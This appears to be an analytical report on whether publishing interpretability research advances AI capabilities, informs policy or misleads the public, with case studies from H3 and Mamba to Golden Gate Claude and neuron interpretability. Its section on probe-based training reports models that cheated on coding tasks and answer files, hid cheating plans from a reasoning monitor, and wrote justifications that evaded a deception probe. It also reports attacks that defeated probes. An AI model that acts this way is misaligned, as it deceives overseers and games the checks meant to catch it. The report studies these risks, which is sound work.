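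The physicists who withheld the carbon value started the first reactor, also in secret, in December 1942. Their test was decisive because a reactor either sustains a chain reaction or doesn't. The evidence for the X-ray laser was limited to ambiguous readings from underground explosions, and the evidence for remote viewing depended on someone's judgement of how well a description matched a place. Interpretability evidence is often closer to these last two, so secrecy seems more likely to preserve mistakes in claims about a model's internals than in a method that either speeds up training or fails.

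The mouse study resembles the present situation most closely. Biologists already knew about the mice from published papers but had trouble using them, much as outsiders can read about Claude 3.5 Haiku's features but can't experiment on them. The result suggests that releasing tools and weights would bring in more new people and questions than papers alone do. The effect might be smaller in interpretability, because researchers who can't get Claude's weights can study Qwen or Gemma instead.

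The wartime studies are harder to apply. An AI company that withholds a method can still use it, unlike an inventor under a secrecy order, so the company would lose less. The people affected would be outsiders who depend on a few leading laboratories for new ideas, like the scientists who depended on foreign research in 1914. But those scientists worked in established fields with their own journals and universities. A young field might suffer more because it has fewer other sources of ideas, or less because its researchers can change topics easily.

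Boudreau and Lakhani's result complicates the case for reporting partial findings, the norm that Olsson and colleagues wanted to establish. The many groups that took up sparse autoencoders after the early reports may have neglected alternatives. A laboratory could wait to release everything until a project is finished, giving other groups more time to try their own ideas. But Boudreau and Lakhani's contest lasted two weeks and was scored automatically. Interpretability researchers have no such score, and during a long delay they might each spend months repeating the same mistake.

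## Has published interpretability work made AI more capable?

The best-documented case of published interpretability research informing model design concerns induction heads, the parts of a transformer that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. In December 2022, nine months after Anthropic's paper on them, a group led from Stanford presented a new kind of language-model layer called H3 and cited Anthropic's work as inspiration. Some people in AI safety saw H3 as a capabilities advance that interpretability had caused. Lawrence Chan recalls that their concern prompted his discussion with Marius Hobbhahn about what to publish.

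### The toy tasks behind H3

In a transformer, attention compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. A state-space model (SSM) reads the text in order and keeps a summary of fixed size:

$$x_i = A x_{i-1} + B u_i, \qquad y_i = C x_i + D u_i$$

Here $u_i$ is the current input, $x_i$ is the summary (called the state), $y_i$ is the output, and training sets the four matrices. The computation grows almost in proportion to the length of the text, but in 2022 these models predicted text noticeably worse than transformers did.

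Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, looked for the reason with two toy tasks. In the induction-head task, a special marker appears within a string of letters and again at the end, and the model has to produce the letter that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model sees pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then "a", and has to answer "2". The pairs change from string to string, so the model can't memorise them during training.

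Fu's team chose these tasks because Olsson and colleagues had argued that the abilities they test account for most in-context learning. The team did not mention that Olsson's evidence for large models was only correlational, but even a provisional claim was enough for them to decide what to test.

| Accuracy of two-layer models (%) | Induction-head task | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
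| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

S4D was a standard state space model (SSM), and Gated State Spaces was a version built for language. In the blog post *H3*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2023) also reported a harder recall test with longer strings and more symbols. The two older SSMs scored 20 and 27 percent, and H3 scored 99 percent.

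The team concluded that SSMs lacked two abilities: remembering what came after a particular event, and comparing the current token with earlier ones. H3 provides both by stacking two SSMs and multiplying their outputs by the input:

$$\text{output} = Q \odot \text{SSM}_{\text{diag}}\big(\text{SSM}_{\text{shift}}(K) \odot V\big)$$

*Q*, *K* and *V* are three learned transformations of the input, and ⊙ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry. Suppose one part of the layer handles the key "a". The shift SSM holds the previous token. When the model reads "2", the previous token is "a", so the first multiplication lets "2" through to the diagonal SSM, which stores it. When the model reads "4", the previous token is "c", so the multiplication blocks it. At the end, the current token is "a" again, so the second multiplication releases the stored "2".

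A transformer does this with two attention heads. The first copies information about each token to the next position, and the second, the induction head, uses that information to find what followed the current token last time. H3's shift SSM does the first head's job. In an appendix, Fu and colleagues sketch an attention-based solution that draws on Olsson's, and they point out that its first layer approximates a shift matrix. So the interpretability work gave them a test and a description of a mechanism that passes it. But they took H3's multiplications from linear attention, an older approximation of attention that needs less compute.

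H3 did much better than earlier SSMs on real text. Its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, was 21.0 on a collection of web pages, compared with 24.0 for Gated State Spaces and 20.6 for a transformer of similar size. A hybrid with ordinary attention in two of its twelve layers reached 19.6. A larger hybrid, with 1.3 billion parameters, generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a similar transformer.

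### From Hyena and Mamba to the hybrids of 2026

Two months later, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) extended this approach in *Hyena Hierarchy*. They wrote that their toy tasks were grounded "in recent work on mechanistic interpretability", and they made the tasks harder to see how quickly each design failed. They also cited Olsson's paper as evidence that attention uses only a small part of its capacity on language, which encouraged them to look for a replacement that needed less compute. Hyena alternates multiplications with long filters that combine information from the whole text, and H3 is the special case with two such steps. At 335 million parameters, Hyena matched a transformer's perplexity with 20 percent less training compute.

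Both designs still applied the same filters at every position, whatever the text contained. A 2025 survey, *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling*, calls this time invariance the main limitation left after H3 and related designs. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, showed why it matters with two tasks, induction heads and selective copying. In selective copying, a model has to remember a few important tokens scattered at random among irrelevant ones, and fixed filters can't separate the two.

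Mamba computes some of the SSM's settings from the current token. With a state of just one number, the update is

$$h_t = e^{a\Delta_t}\,h_{t-1} + \frac{e^{a\Delta_t}-1}{a}\,b_t x_t, \qquad a < 0$$

where the model chooses $\Delta_t$ and $b_t$ after seeing the token $x_t$. If $\Delta_t$ is large, $e^{a\Delta_t}$ is close to zero, so the model forgets its old state and records the new token. If $\Delta_t$ is close to zero, the state hardly changes and the model ignores the token.

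This change ruled out the usual fast way of training SSMs, so Gu and Dao had to write an algorithm that suited the memory of graphics chips. Their 3-billion-parameter model matched transformers twice its size, and Mamba generated text about five times as fast as transformers of similar size.

The early models did not become dominant. Lambert (2026), in *Olmo hybrid and future LLM architectures*, attributes this to difficult implementation and training, poor open-source tools, and a loss of quality as the models grew. A model with a fixed-size state also cannot repeat a long enough text word for word, because it runs out of room, while a transformer can look back at every token.

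Developers have since combined the two designs. Lambert lists Qwen 3.5, Kimi Linear and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano among recent hybrids. In Qwen3-Next, an earlier Alibaba model, three recurrent layers precede each attention layer. Raschka explains in *Hybrid attention* that the recurrent layers process most of the text with little compute, while the attention layers give the model access to individual tokens. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super has 40 layers of Mamba-2, a later version of Mamba, and 8 attention layers, by Lockwood's count in *Nemotron 3*. It also has 40 mixture-of-experts layers, which use only some of their weights for each token.

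These models are past the experimental stage. When Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Ultra, a hybrid with 550 billion parameters, the newsletter article *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big* named Qwen 3.5 among the most capable open-weight models for building agents. NVIDIA (2026) reports that the base version of Ultra is significantly more accurate than those of DeepSeek v3.2, Kimi-K2 and other models from 2025. Its researchers attribute the better accuracy per parameter to a new design for the expert layers. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* credits the Mamba-attention hybrid with improving the trade-off between speed and accuracy. Mamba therefore seems to help these models mostly by reducing the computation they need, especially for long texts.

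Some hybrids have a weaker link to interpretability research than others. Qwen3-Next's recurrent layers, called Gated DeltaNet, combine ideas from Mamba-2 with an update rule from separate research on linear attention. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the architectures of their leading models, so outsiders can't tell whether those models contain similar layers.

### How much sooner did it happen?

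Chan was not very worried after H3 and thought it should not change anyone's mind much. Other authors had credited interpretability with capability advances before, and as far as he knew, none of those advances had contributed to a state-of-the-art model. He also recognised that such cases are hard to learn from, because so few advances last that each provides little evidence, yet a single lasting one could have a very large effect.

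After reading the Mamba paper, Chan called this line of work the strongest argument that interpretability has concrete capability externalities. He and Neel Nanda had previously argued that such advances were "extremely unlikely to improve frontier models", but he now thought that argument was substantially weaker. The hybrid models of 2026 have weakened it further, at least for open-weight models.

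Chan still gave interpretability little of the credit. Researchers had long studied how models do toy tasks, and Gu and Dao didn't use the measure of induction or the repeated-random-text test from Olsson's paper. Someone who replied to Chan said they could imagine SSMs reaching the same point without any interpretability research, and added that "being inspired by" is not a quantitative claim.

A rough estimate needs three quantities: the chance that people who build AI use the result, the size of the gain, and how much sooner the gain came than it otherwise would have. If $p$, $g$ and $t$ stand for these, the expected effect is

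$$E = p \times g \times t$$

Because the three multiply, even a large gain has no effect if builders would have found it at the same time anyway.

For H3, $p$ would have looked low in 2022, and no leading developer appears to have used H3 itself since. But major open-weight models now use its successors, so the idea should count as used.

H3 improved perplexity much less when the model also had attention layers. By itself, H3 closed 3.0 of the 3.4 points of perplexity between Gated State Spaces and the transformer. But Fu and colleagues also tested a hybrid of Gated State Spaces and two attention layers, which reached 19.8, already 0.8 points better than the transformer. The H3 hybrid was only 0.2 points better still. Most of its advantage over the transformer therefore came from combining attention with an SSM, rather than from H3 itself. This second comparison is probably more relevant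 to today's models, which are hybrids, although their recurrent layers are much better than H3 or Gated State Spaces.

Several things suggest the gain came months sooner rather than years, though this is the hardest part to estimate. Fu and colleagues credit associative recall to a 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba, Geoffrey Hinton and others, which predates the induction heads research. Gu and Dao call selection "quite natural" and cite a 2020 paper of their own that already let the step size Δ vary over time. They also list several other groups' attempts to replace attention. Olsson's paper probably led people to a useful test sooner than they would otherwise have found it, and it may have convinced them that the test mattered for real language.

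To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the new designs make a model 30 percent cheaper to run. If builders had a one-in-five chance of using them and got them three months early, the expected effect is equivalent to having that saving for about 18 days. If builders were certain to use them and got them a year early, the effect is 20 times as large. Events since 2022 have raised the estimate of $p$, but nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had kept the paper private.

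### Attention sinks

Christopher Potts, a Stanford professor who works on interpretability, thinks sceptics give the field too little credit. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, he lists H3 among the field's successes, along with a 2013 method for visualising image networks that its inventors used to find a better classifier. He also cites research on attention sinks and outlier values.

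An attention head divides its attention among the available tokens, in shares that add up to one. When no token is relevant, the attention still has to go somewhere, and in many models it goes to the first token, whatever that token is. Researchers call this an attention sink. Outlier values are a few entries in a model's internal activity that are far larger than the rest, and they often occur at the same tokens.

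In 2023 Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues used attention sinks to fix a problem with generating very long texts. Software for this task saves memory by dropping the oldest tokens, but the quality of the model's output collapsed once the first token was gone. Xiao's team kept the first few tokens along with the most recent ones, and models then ran stably over millions of tokens. The analysis of sinks led directly to this improvement, but the gain was limited because the model still couldn't use the dropped text.

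A more recent improvement came from Alibaba's Qwen team. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added a gate to the output of each attention head:

$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(XW_\theta)$$

*Y* is the head's output before gating, *X* is the input to the layer, and σ turns each gating score into a number between 0 and 1. When those numbers are near 0, a head with nothing useful to contribute adds almost nothing. On average across layers, 46.7 percent of attention went to the first token in a model without gates, compared with 4.8 percent in a model with them.

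In a 15-billion-parameter model, the gate lowered perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76 and raised the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 58.8 to 60.8 percent. Adding extra experts with twice as many parameters as the gate lowered perplexity only to 5.96. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on much more text, the gate raised the MMLU score by only half a point. Gated models also scored over 10 points higher on RULER, a test of long texts, and tolerated faster training that made ordinary models fail. The gates added less than 2 percent to the running time.

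Other developers have adopted the idea. Trinity, an open-weight model from early 2026, uses a similar gate. According to Raschka's *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, the gate reduces attention sinks and made training more stable. Developers are therefore likely to use the idea, and the gain is modest but real.

Whether interpretability produced the gate is less clear. Neural networks have used gates since the 1990s, and Qiu and colleagues compared more than 30 variants to find out where one helps most. They mention that the sinks disappeared mainly to help explain their results. Earlier research on sinks helped them understand the improvement and may have persuaded others to adopt it, but they seem to have found it by trial and error. Potts would probably still count this as interpretability, because he includes informal analysis that relies on intuition and experiment.

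### Using interpretability to train models

Companies can also use interpretability tools to train models. In early 2026, researchers at Goodfire reported using probes to reduce hallucinations (false claims that a model makes up) in Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight Google model. They trained the probes to recognise claims that were probably false, then used the probes' readings as a reward to teach the model to correct itself. According to Goodfire, the trained model was 58 percent less likely to hallucinate and did as well as before on standard benchmarks.

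In 2025 Anthropic researchers described a different method based on persona vectors. Training on flawed data can push a model towards a trait such as flattery. The researchers added the trait's persona vector to the model's activity during training, so that training would not need to change the model's weights as much in that direction, and removed it afterwards. The models, which had 7 or 8 billion parameters, picked up less of the trait and kept most of their general ability.

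Critics think this kind of training teaches models to evade the tool, and some experimental evidence supports them. In 2025 OpenAI researchers penalised a model whenever a monitor found plans to cheat in its written reasoning. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down its plans. This monitor read written reasoning rather than internal activity, but Luke Bailey and colleagues had already found that attackers could defeat probes, which do read internal activity. They designed inputs that cut one probe's detection rate from 100 percent to zero, while 90 percent of the attacks still worked.

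An early 2026 experiment by Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues was closer to what Goodfire proposes. They trained a model on coding problems that it could cheat on by writing the expected answers into its program, and penalised it when a deception probe activated. In some runs, the model learned to justify its cheating in ways that did not activate the probe. When the penalty was strong enough and the researchers limited how far the model could drift from its original version, the model became honest. The objection therefore describes a real risk, but the result depends on how developers train the model.

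Goodfire reduced one version of the risk by running its probe on a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training couldn't satisfy the probe by changing its own internal activity. It could still learn to write text that misled the probe, as Taufeeque's model did.

Judged by the three quantities above, these methods have had little effect on capabilities so far. Both experiments used small models, and no leading developer has announced that it trains its main models on probe readings. A model that makes fewer things up is more useful, but it isn't better at difficult research or programming, and developers have other ways to reduce hallucinations. However, the formula leaves out the harm critics fear most, that developers will lose a working detector, so a method could be dangerous even if it added almost nothing to capabilities.

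Anthropic came closest to using these tools on a leading model when its researchers fixed training problems they had found by monitoring Claude Mythos Preview. Those fixes may have made the model more capable as well as safer. But Anthropic had built the tools itself and would have had them even if it had published nothing. Publication adds to the effect only by letting competitors do the same.

### Has any major gain depended on interpretability?

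In one forum discussion, a researcher claimed that nobody had used interpretability to make a "major counterfactual contribution to capabilities". The researcher would not treat a paper introducing a technique as the main evidence that the technique works, because the paper's authors have a stake in the answer. In another discussion, someone asked for one substantial advance that interpretability had decisively influenced, and the only specific answer was Hyena.

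An opponent of the first claim thought it ignored influence that is hard to trace. The opponent argued that Chris Olah's work had shaped how many people think about neural networks, much as a good linear algebra textbook shapes how its readers think about mathematics, and that some of them must have built better models as a result. The researcher who made the claim doubted this, because the intuitions that seemed most important for capabilities had come from elsewhere. Neither could offer a measurement. Citations don't settle the question, because researchers may cite a fashionable paper that barely affected their work or absorb an idea without citing its source.

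Sceptics also cite the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", the principle that simple methods with more computing power tend to beat designs that rely on human insight. If this is right, most designs inspired by interpretability will fail as models grow. When someone asked for exceptions to the lesson other than attention, one answer included better ways of encoding the positions of words in a text. Potts uses the same example against the sceptics. He says researchers improved these encodings by carefully studying what transformers had learned, which he calls interpretability "in a broad sense". Both sides agree that the improvement lasted, so they disagree partly about whether the research behind it counts as interpretability.

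In 2023 Chan could say that no advance inspired by interpretability had lasted as models grew. By 2026 there was evidence against that claim. Mamba layers now handle much of the processing in a model with 550 billion parameters, and Gu and Dao say they built the selection mechanism partly on intuition from the induction-heads task. The sceptics' other claim, that such advances did not depend on interpretability research, has held up better. Nobody has shown that Nvidia or Alibaba would lack these designs without Anthropic's paper, and earlier work on associative recall and selection suggests that they would have had them fairly soon. A second case like Mamba would be harder to dismiss, especially if it came from a tool that had no older equivalent.

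The answer also affects how much benefit publication must bring to be worthwhile. One participant in the debate over H3 argued that interpretability had led to just as few lasting improvements in alignment as in capabilities, and that many more people were trying to use it for capabilities. Potts's essay offers some support for this. He is confident that interpretability has improved models, but in August 2025 he wrote that he still had no success story in safety. His example was an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively. As far as the public knows, OpenAI found and fixed the problem by studying the model's behaviour, without analysing its internals. Eight months later, Anthropic used evidence from the model's internals in the Mythos Preview system card. This may be the kind of example he wanted, though outsiders can't check how much that evidence contributed.

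## Public demonstrations and their effect on policy and public understanding

Potts was looking for a safety success inside the models, but publishing interpretability research might also help by changing what people outside the field know, because officials, journalists and voters influence how much money and attention the work gets. Some may learn what researchers can and can't see inside a model, while others may come to believe the problem is nearly solved.

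### One day with Golden Gate Claude

In May 2024, two days after publishing its research on Claude 3 Sonnet's features, Anthropic put a modified copy of the model on its website for 24 hours. Its researchers had turned up one feature, an internal pattern that represents the Golden Gate Bridge. When users asked how to spend ten dollars, Claude suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When they asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge. Anthropic explained that it had neither retrained Claude nor told it to play a role. The demonstration let anyone see how changing one internal pattern affected an ordinary conversation.

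People still use the demonstration to explain the field. In *Popular Mechanistic Interpretability*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the host told listeners that if they had played with the model or laughed at the examples online, they already had an intuitive sense of what features can do. Mark Bissell of Goodfire began a 2025 talk, published by AI Engineer, by asking what makes a model obsessed with a bridge. As late as November 2026, Booth's TIME article *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* used the bridge as an example of a concept that researchers can locate. These examples show that communicators find the demonstration useful, but they are weaker evidence that audiences understood it.

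The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration correctly showed that people can find a meaningful pattern inside a model and use it to change the model's behaviour. It showed little about how much of a model researchers understand. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If so, the researchers had found at most about 3 percent of them. The bridge was also an unusually easy feature to demonstrate. When Anthropic later amplified a feature for risky code in Claude Mythos Preview, the model refused more often. Someone who had seen only the bridge demonstration would probably not expect that.

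Hosted tools let the public examine features themselves. One Neuronpedia page, for example, lists words that a feature makes a model more likely to write, including "clean", "cleaner", "slate" and "linen", but also "robe" and "ashore". The page had no comments. Visitors have to decide whether the feature stands for cleanliness or for something that also covers robes and going ashore. This is closer to what researchers do than chatting with a model about a bridge, but it takes patience, and the people who make the effort were probably already interested.

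### Which research reached policy

A citation or a record of who wrote a document can show that published research influenced policy, but the order of events alone cannot.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei asked governments to require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He also asked for export controls on chips, which he hoped would give interpretability more time to mature. He opposed making interpretability tests compulsory because the methods were so undeveloped that it wasn't clear what a law should require.

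Three months later the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which calls for investment in research on interpretability, control and robustness. It recommends that DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, lead a programme with two civilian agencies. The reasoning resembles Amodei's. The plan warns that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes AI hard to rely on in defence. But the passage doesn't credit his essay, and the government's interest was much older, since DARPA had run a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021.

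The link through Dean Ball, who helped draft the plan as a White House adviser and later joined OpenAI, is better documented. In his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he recalls writing about interpretability in 2024, when he doubted that anyone would ever explain neural networks perfectly, and says he has always had a soft spot for the field. So at least one drafter followed the research before Amodei wrote his essay. Interpretability could plausibly have entered the plan through him, though nobody appears to have said publicly who proposed the item.

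Anthropic is on record as having suggested disclosure rules to a California state task force, though Amodei acknowledges that the task force had raised some of the same ideas itself. The company later endorsed the bill that became California's transparency act, but the act doesn't require developers to report on their models' internals, so it leaves out the part of the proposal that concerned interpretability. This shows that a company influenced a disclosure law, but not that published interpretability research did.

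The clearest case of influence is the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by 30 countries. Stephen Casper, whom Hobbhahn and Chan had consulted two years earlier, was one of its writers. For the January 2025 edition, the writers reviewed published interpretability research and concluded that developers still understood little about how their models work. They needed published papers to reach that judgement, which gave governments a more sceptical picture than the bridge demonstration had given the public.

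Research funding is harder to attribute to published research. The UK AISI included interpretability in the Alignment Project, a fund it launched in July 2025 with Anthropic among its backers. Officials almost certainly knew the published work when they chose the subject, but Anthropic's support may have influenced them as much as its papers did. There appears to be no public evidence connecting any of these decisions to Golden Gate Claude.

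### A workspace in Claude, and the question of consciousness

The Jacobian lens, Anthropic's method for reading which words a model is ready to output, became a public test of how well a company can explain a difficult result. Anthropic's researchers took the term "global workspace" from a theory of human consciousness, so people were bound to ask whether Claude is conscious.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a post for general readers, addresses whether Claude is conscious by separating two meanings of the word. Phenomenal consciousness is the capacity to have experiences. A thought is access conscious if its owner can report it, reason with it and use it to guide action. According to Anthropic, the experiments don't show that Claude has experiences, and perhaps no experiment could. But the company thinks they have "something substantial to say" about access consciousness.

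Two experiments support that claim best. In one, the researchers asked Claude four questions, about France's capital, language, continent and currency, and swapped "France" for "China" in the J-space, the part of the model's activity that the lens can read. Claude answered "Beijing", "Chinese", "Asia" and "Yuan", which suggests that four different computations used the same internal representation. In the other, they removed the J-space's most active contents. Claude still wrote fluently and classified sentiment about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning dropped almost to zero.

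Anthropic included several caveats in the post. The brain's workspace depends on signals that circulate in loops, while Claude's processing passes through the network once for each token. Claude's workspace consists almost entirely of words, and the lens captures it only approximately. The technical paper adds caveats that the post omits. Its researchers describe their boundary between the workspace and the final layers as "somewhat post-hoc". They found that the logit lens, the older and simpler method, captures much of the same structure. In some models, the transition between layers was more gradual than the sharp one they illustrated in Sonnet 4.5.

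The last omission matters because the post presents the workspace as having emerged in "modern language models like Claude". The post also makes one finding sound simpler than earlier evidence suggests. It states that Claude picks the rhyme word in advance when writing a couplet, without saying how often. Lindsey and colleagues had found signs of such planning in only about half the poems they examined, though with a different model and method.

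The neuroscientist Erik Hoel published the most detailed public criticism, *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness*, in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective. It makes two main objections, one of which concerns testing. Scientists test a theory of consciousness by comparing what it predicts is conscious with what a subject reports. Anthropic's lens finds the workspace by looking for activity that leads to reports. Hoel argues that the prediction and the evidence therefore come from the same source and can never disagree, so the theory can't fail.

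Hoel also objects that comparable models may lack the workspace. Someone at the company Prime Intellect ran Anthropic's released code on a range of open models, and Hoel saw no sharp division into early, workspace and output layers. He argues that if these models can reason and converse much as Claude does without a workspace, the workspace can't explain much about Claude. He stresses that the analysis was early and not an exact replication. Nanda's team had found similar but less clean bands of layers in Qwen, which suggests that the difference between models is one of degree.

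Hoel's point about testing is strong against treating the workspace as evidence of experience, which Anthropic said it was not. It is weaker against the narrower claim about reasoning, because the experiments behind that claim could have failed. The definition of the lens does not guarantee that swapping one country for another will change four different answers, or that removing the J-space will damage reasoning and leave fluency intact. Hoel himself calls the work an interesting paper on how reportable information may help models reason in several steps.

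He was more worried about the publicity. He thought the surrounding press implied that language models now lack only phenomenal consciousness. He also thought that hints of consciousness help a company attract staff and keep customers attached to its products. He has an interest too, since he is starting an organisation to develop better theories of consciousness. Journalists could find suggestive language in the source material. Mint opened an article on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with an experiment in which researchers told the model to count to five and "introspect deeply" at the same time. Anthropic's own post describes Claude as "privately noticing" things and having words on its mind.

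Publishing the full paper made this criticism possible. Hoel took his best evidence from caveats in the paper, and the test on open models depended on the released code. Outsiders still can't tell whether Sonnet's sharp division is typical of other Claude models.

### Do most neurons have one meaning?

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence that made neural networks look tangled. He had helped create the view he was disputing.

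In 2023 Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explained superposition to general readers with an example of two neurons that together represent five concepts. Neuron A at 0.5 and neuron B at 0 represent "dog", while A at 1 and B at 0.5 represent "apple". Neither neuron represents a concept by itself, which is why much of the field turned to sparse autoencoders.

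The best-known example was a neuron in InceptionV1, a Google image model from 2014, that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes. It also responds to foxes' faces and the corners of pool tables, but round shapes suppress it. He believes that neurons mostly respond to groups of related things and extend to new ones during training. One neuron in a language model detected the letters "iy", then came to respond to "diy", and later to "do it yourself".

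Cammarata's essay became famous for its estimates of how many neurons in language models can be interpreted. According to Hindustan Times, he and his colleagues at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7 percent of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons in 2023, but he now estimates that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. His preliminary estimate for Qwen3-32B, a much newer open model, is roughly 90 percent.

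| Project | Model | What researchers counted | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | All neurons | A description that predicts the neuron's responses well | 1.7% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | GPT-2 XL | 500 random neurons | One main meaning | About 70% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles | One main job, often with small related offshoots | Roughly 90% |

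The sample of 500 is large enough. Chance alone would move the estimate by only about 4 percentage points either way, since

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{500}} \approx 0.04$$

The 1.7 percent and 70 percent figures come from different tests. In 2023, GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron and then used it to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each word in a text. For 1.7 percent of neurons, the predictions scored above 0.7, which means they explained at least about half the variation in the real responses ($0.7^2 \approx 0.49$). A neuron can have one main meaning and still fail this test, for example because the description misses its weaker responses. Some of the rise from 1.7 to 70 percent therefore comes from better tools, and some comes from an easier test. Separating the two would require applying the same test to both sets of descriptions.

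For the Qwen figure, Cammarata counted the positive and negative ends, or poles, of each neuron's activity separately. A neuron with one job at each pole would count as two successes even if the jobs were unrelated. If 90 percent of poles had one job and a neuron's two poles were independent, both poles would have one job in only $0.9^2 = 81$ percent of neurons, and fewer still would have one job overall. As Mowshowitz concluded in his review of the dispute, interpretability did not make a like-for-like jump from 1.7 to 90 percent.

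Neel Nanda called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thought Cammarata defined a single meaning too loosely and that several of the essay's examples still looked mixed. He also doubted that understanding neurons one at a time would give a complete picture. He gave Hindustan Times readers a deliberately silly example, in which a neuron for pointed objects might form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, not counting larger groups.

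Cammarata argues that the parts constrain one another, as in a crossword, so the work should get easier as researchers understand more of them. He calls the idea that this might be most of what the field needs "highly speculative".

A looser definition also makes it easier to find a common theme after the fact. In his newsletter, Ball imagines a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and insulin, and suggests that what they share could be that they are all made in Italy. Ball meant the example to support Cammarata's case, but a clever observer can find something in common among the items in almost any list. A proposed meaning is more convincing if it predicts something new, as the V shape predicts a response to V-shaped flames.

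*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper that Cammarata had promised, appeared 26 days after the essay. It reports that neurons are sparse, concisely describable and predictable. To address the worry about flexible labels, it compares neurons with random directions in the model's activity, since an observer who can explain anything will explain random directions too. The tests of the descriptions include simulation, the kind of test OpenAI used in 2023. Goodfire published the paper itself, with an atlas of neurons that anyone can browse.

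Soon afterwards, two Anthropic researchers, Shone and Dunlap (2026), looked at what a neuron adds to a model's output instead of only what activates it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. That neuron looks mixed when judged by what activates it, but its output is the same in both cases. The result supports Cammarata's optimism and also shows how much the answer depends on whether a neuron is judged by what activates it or by what it adds to the output.

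### Attention, money and false reassurance

The dispute over Cammarata's essay shows how quickly open publication can lead to scrutiny and revision. Other researchers challenged his definition within days. He revised the text on 30 October to make clear that the famous neuron still detects cats and cars, according to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*. By late November, a fuller paper and a related study by researchers elsewhere had appeared. Because the models were public, critics could examine the neurons as well as the argument.

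The essay also attracted commercial interest. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. The essay can't explain all of that interest, since Goodfire was already worth $1.25 billion in February, long before the essay came out. Two of the most excited public reactions came from OpenAI employees, Ball and another who writes as Roon, though there is no evidence that the talks influenced them.

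The excitement was greatest among people who don't do this research. One observer quoted by Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI staff outside interpretability treated the essay as a second coming, while interpretability researchers called it fine. Some headlines claimed more than the essay did. Xataka's Spanish-language *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad para entender* announced that a scientist believes he is about to solve the problem, though the article explains that he offers only an ambitious hypothesis. *Cea mai nouă teorie despre „neuronii” IA influențează temerile*, from the Romanian television site Știrile ProTV, tied the theory to fears that AI could destroy humanity. Other coverage was more careful. In the summary under the headline of *AI's black box may not be so black after all*, Van Rooyen (2026) told South African readers that experts considered the findings unverified.

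Companies can also arrange coverage that reaches the public before outsiders can check a result. In November 2026 Goodfire gave TIME exclusive early access to a paper on using signals from inside a model to train it. Goodfire's researchers had given models maths puzzles and a file of answers they were not supposed to open. Ordinary training taught the models to open the file almost every time, and the researchers then used a probe to penalise this. Booth reported in TIME that Goodfire had tested the technique only on models about 1/300th the size of the most advanced ones, but the headline presented it as a new way to control AI's behaviour.

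The most serious cost would be false reassurance, because "most neurons have one meaning" sounds like "researchers can understand most of what a model does". Suppose that a dangerous behaviour depends on ten neurons and that researchers understand each neuron with a probability of 90 percent. If those chances were independent, they would understand all ten only about a third of the time:

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

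At 70 percent, the figure falls to about 3 percent. Researchers may not need to understand every neuron to notice a danger, so the figure overstates the difficulty. But an official who hears "90 percent" may relax much more than the evidence justifies, especially after reading about what solving interpretability would make possible. Ball describes developers switching off a model's tendency to cheat and scanning it for deception in real time, though he warns that Cammarata may be wrong.

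Nobody appears to have published a survey or experiment measuring how Golden Gate Claude, the Jacobian lens or Cammarata's essay changed what people believe about AI. Related experiments give some reason for concern. In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues found that people without expertise in neuroscience rated explanations of psychological findings as more satisfying when they included irrelevant facts about the brain, and that the effect was strongest for bad explanations. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that people who saw an AI's explanation were more likely to accept its answer, whether or not the answer was right.

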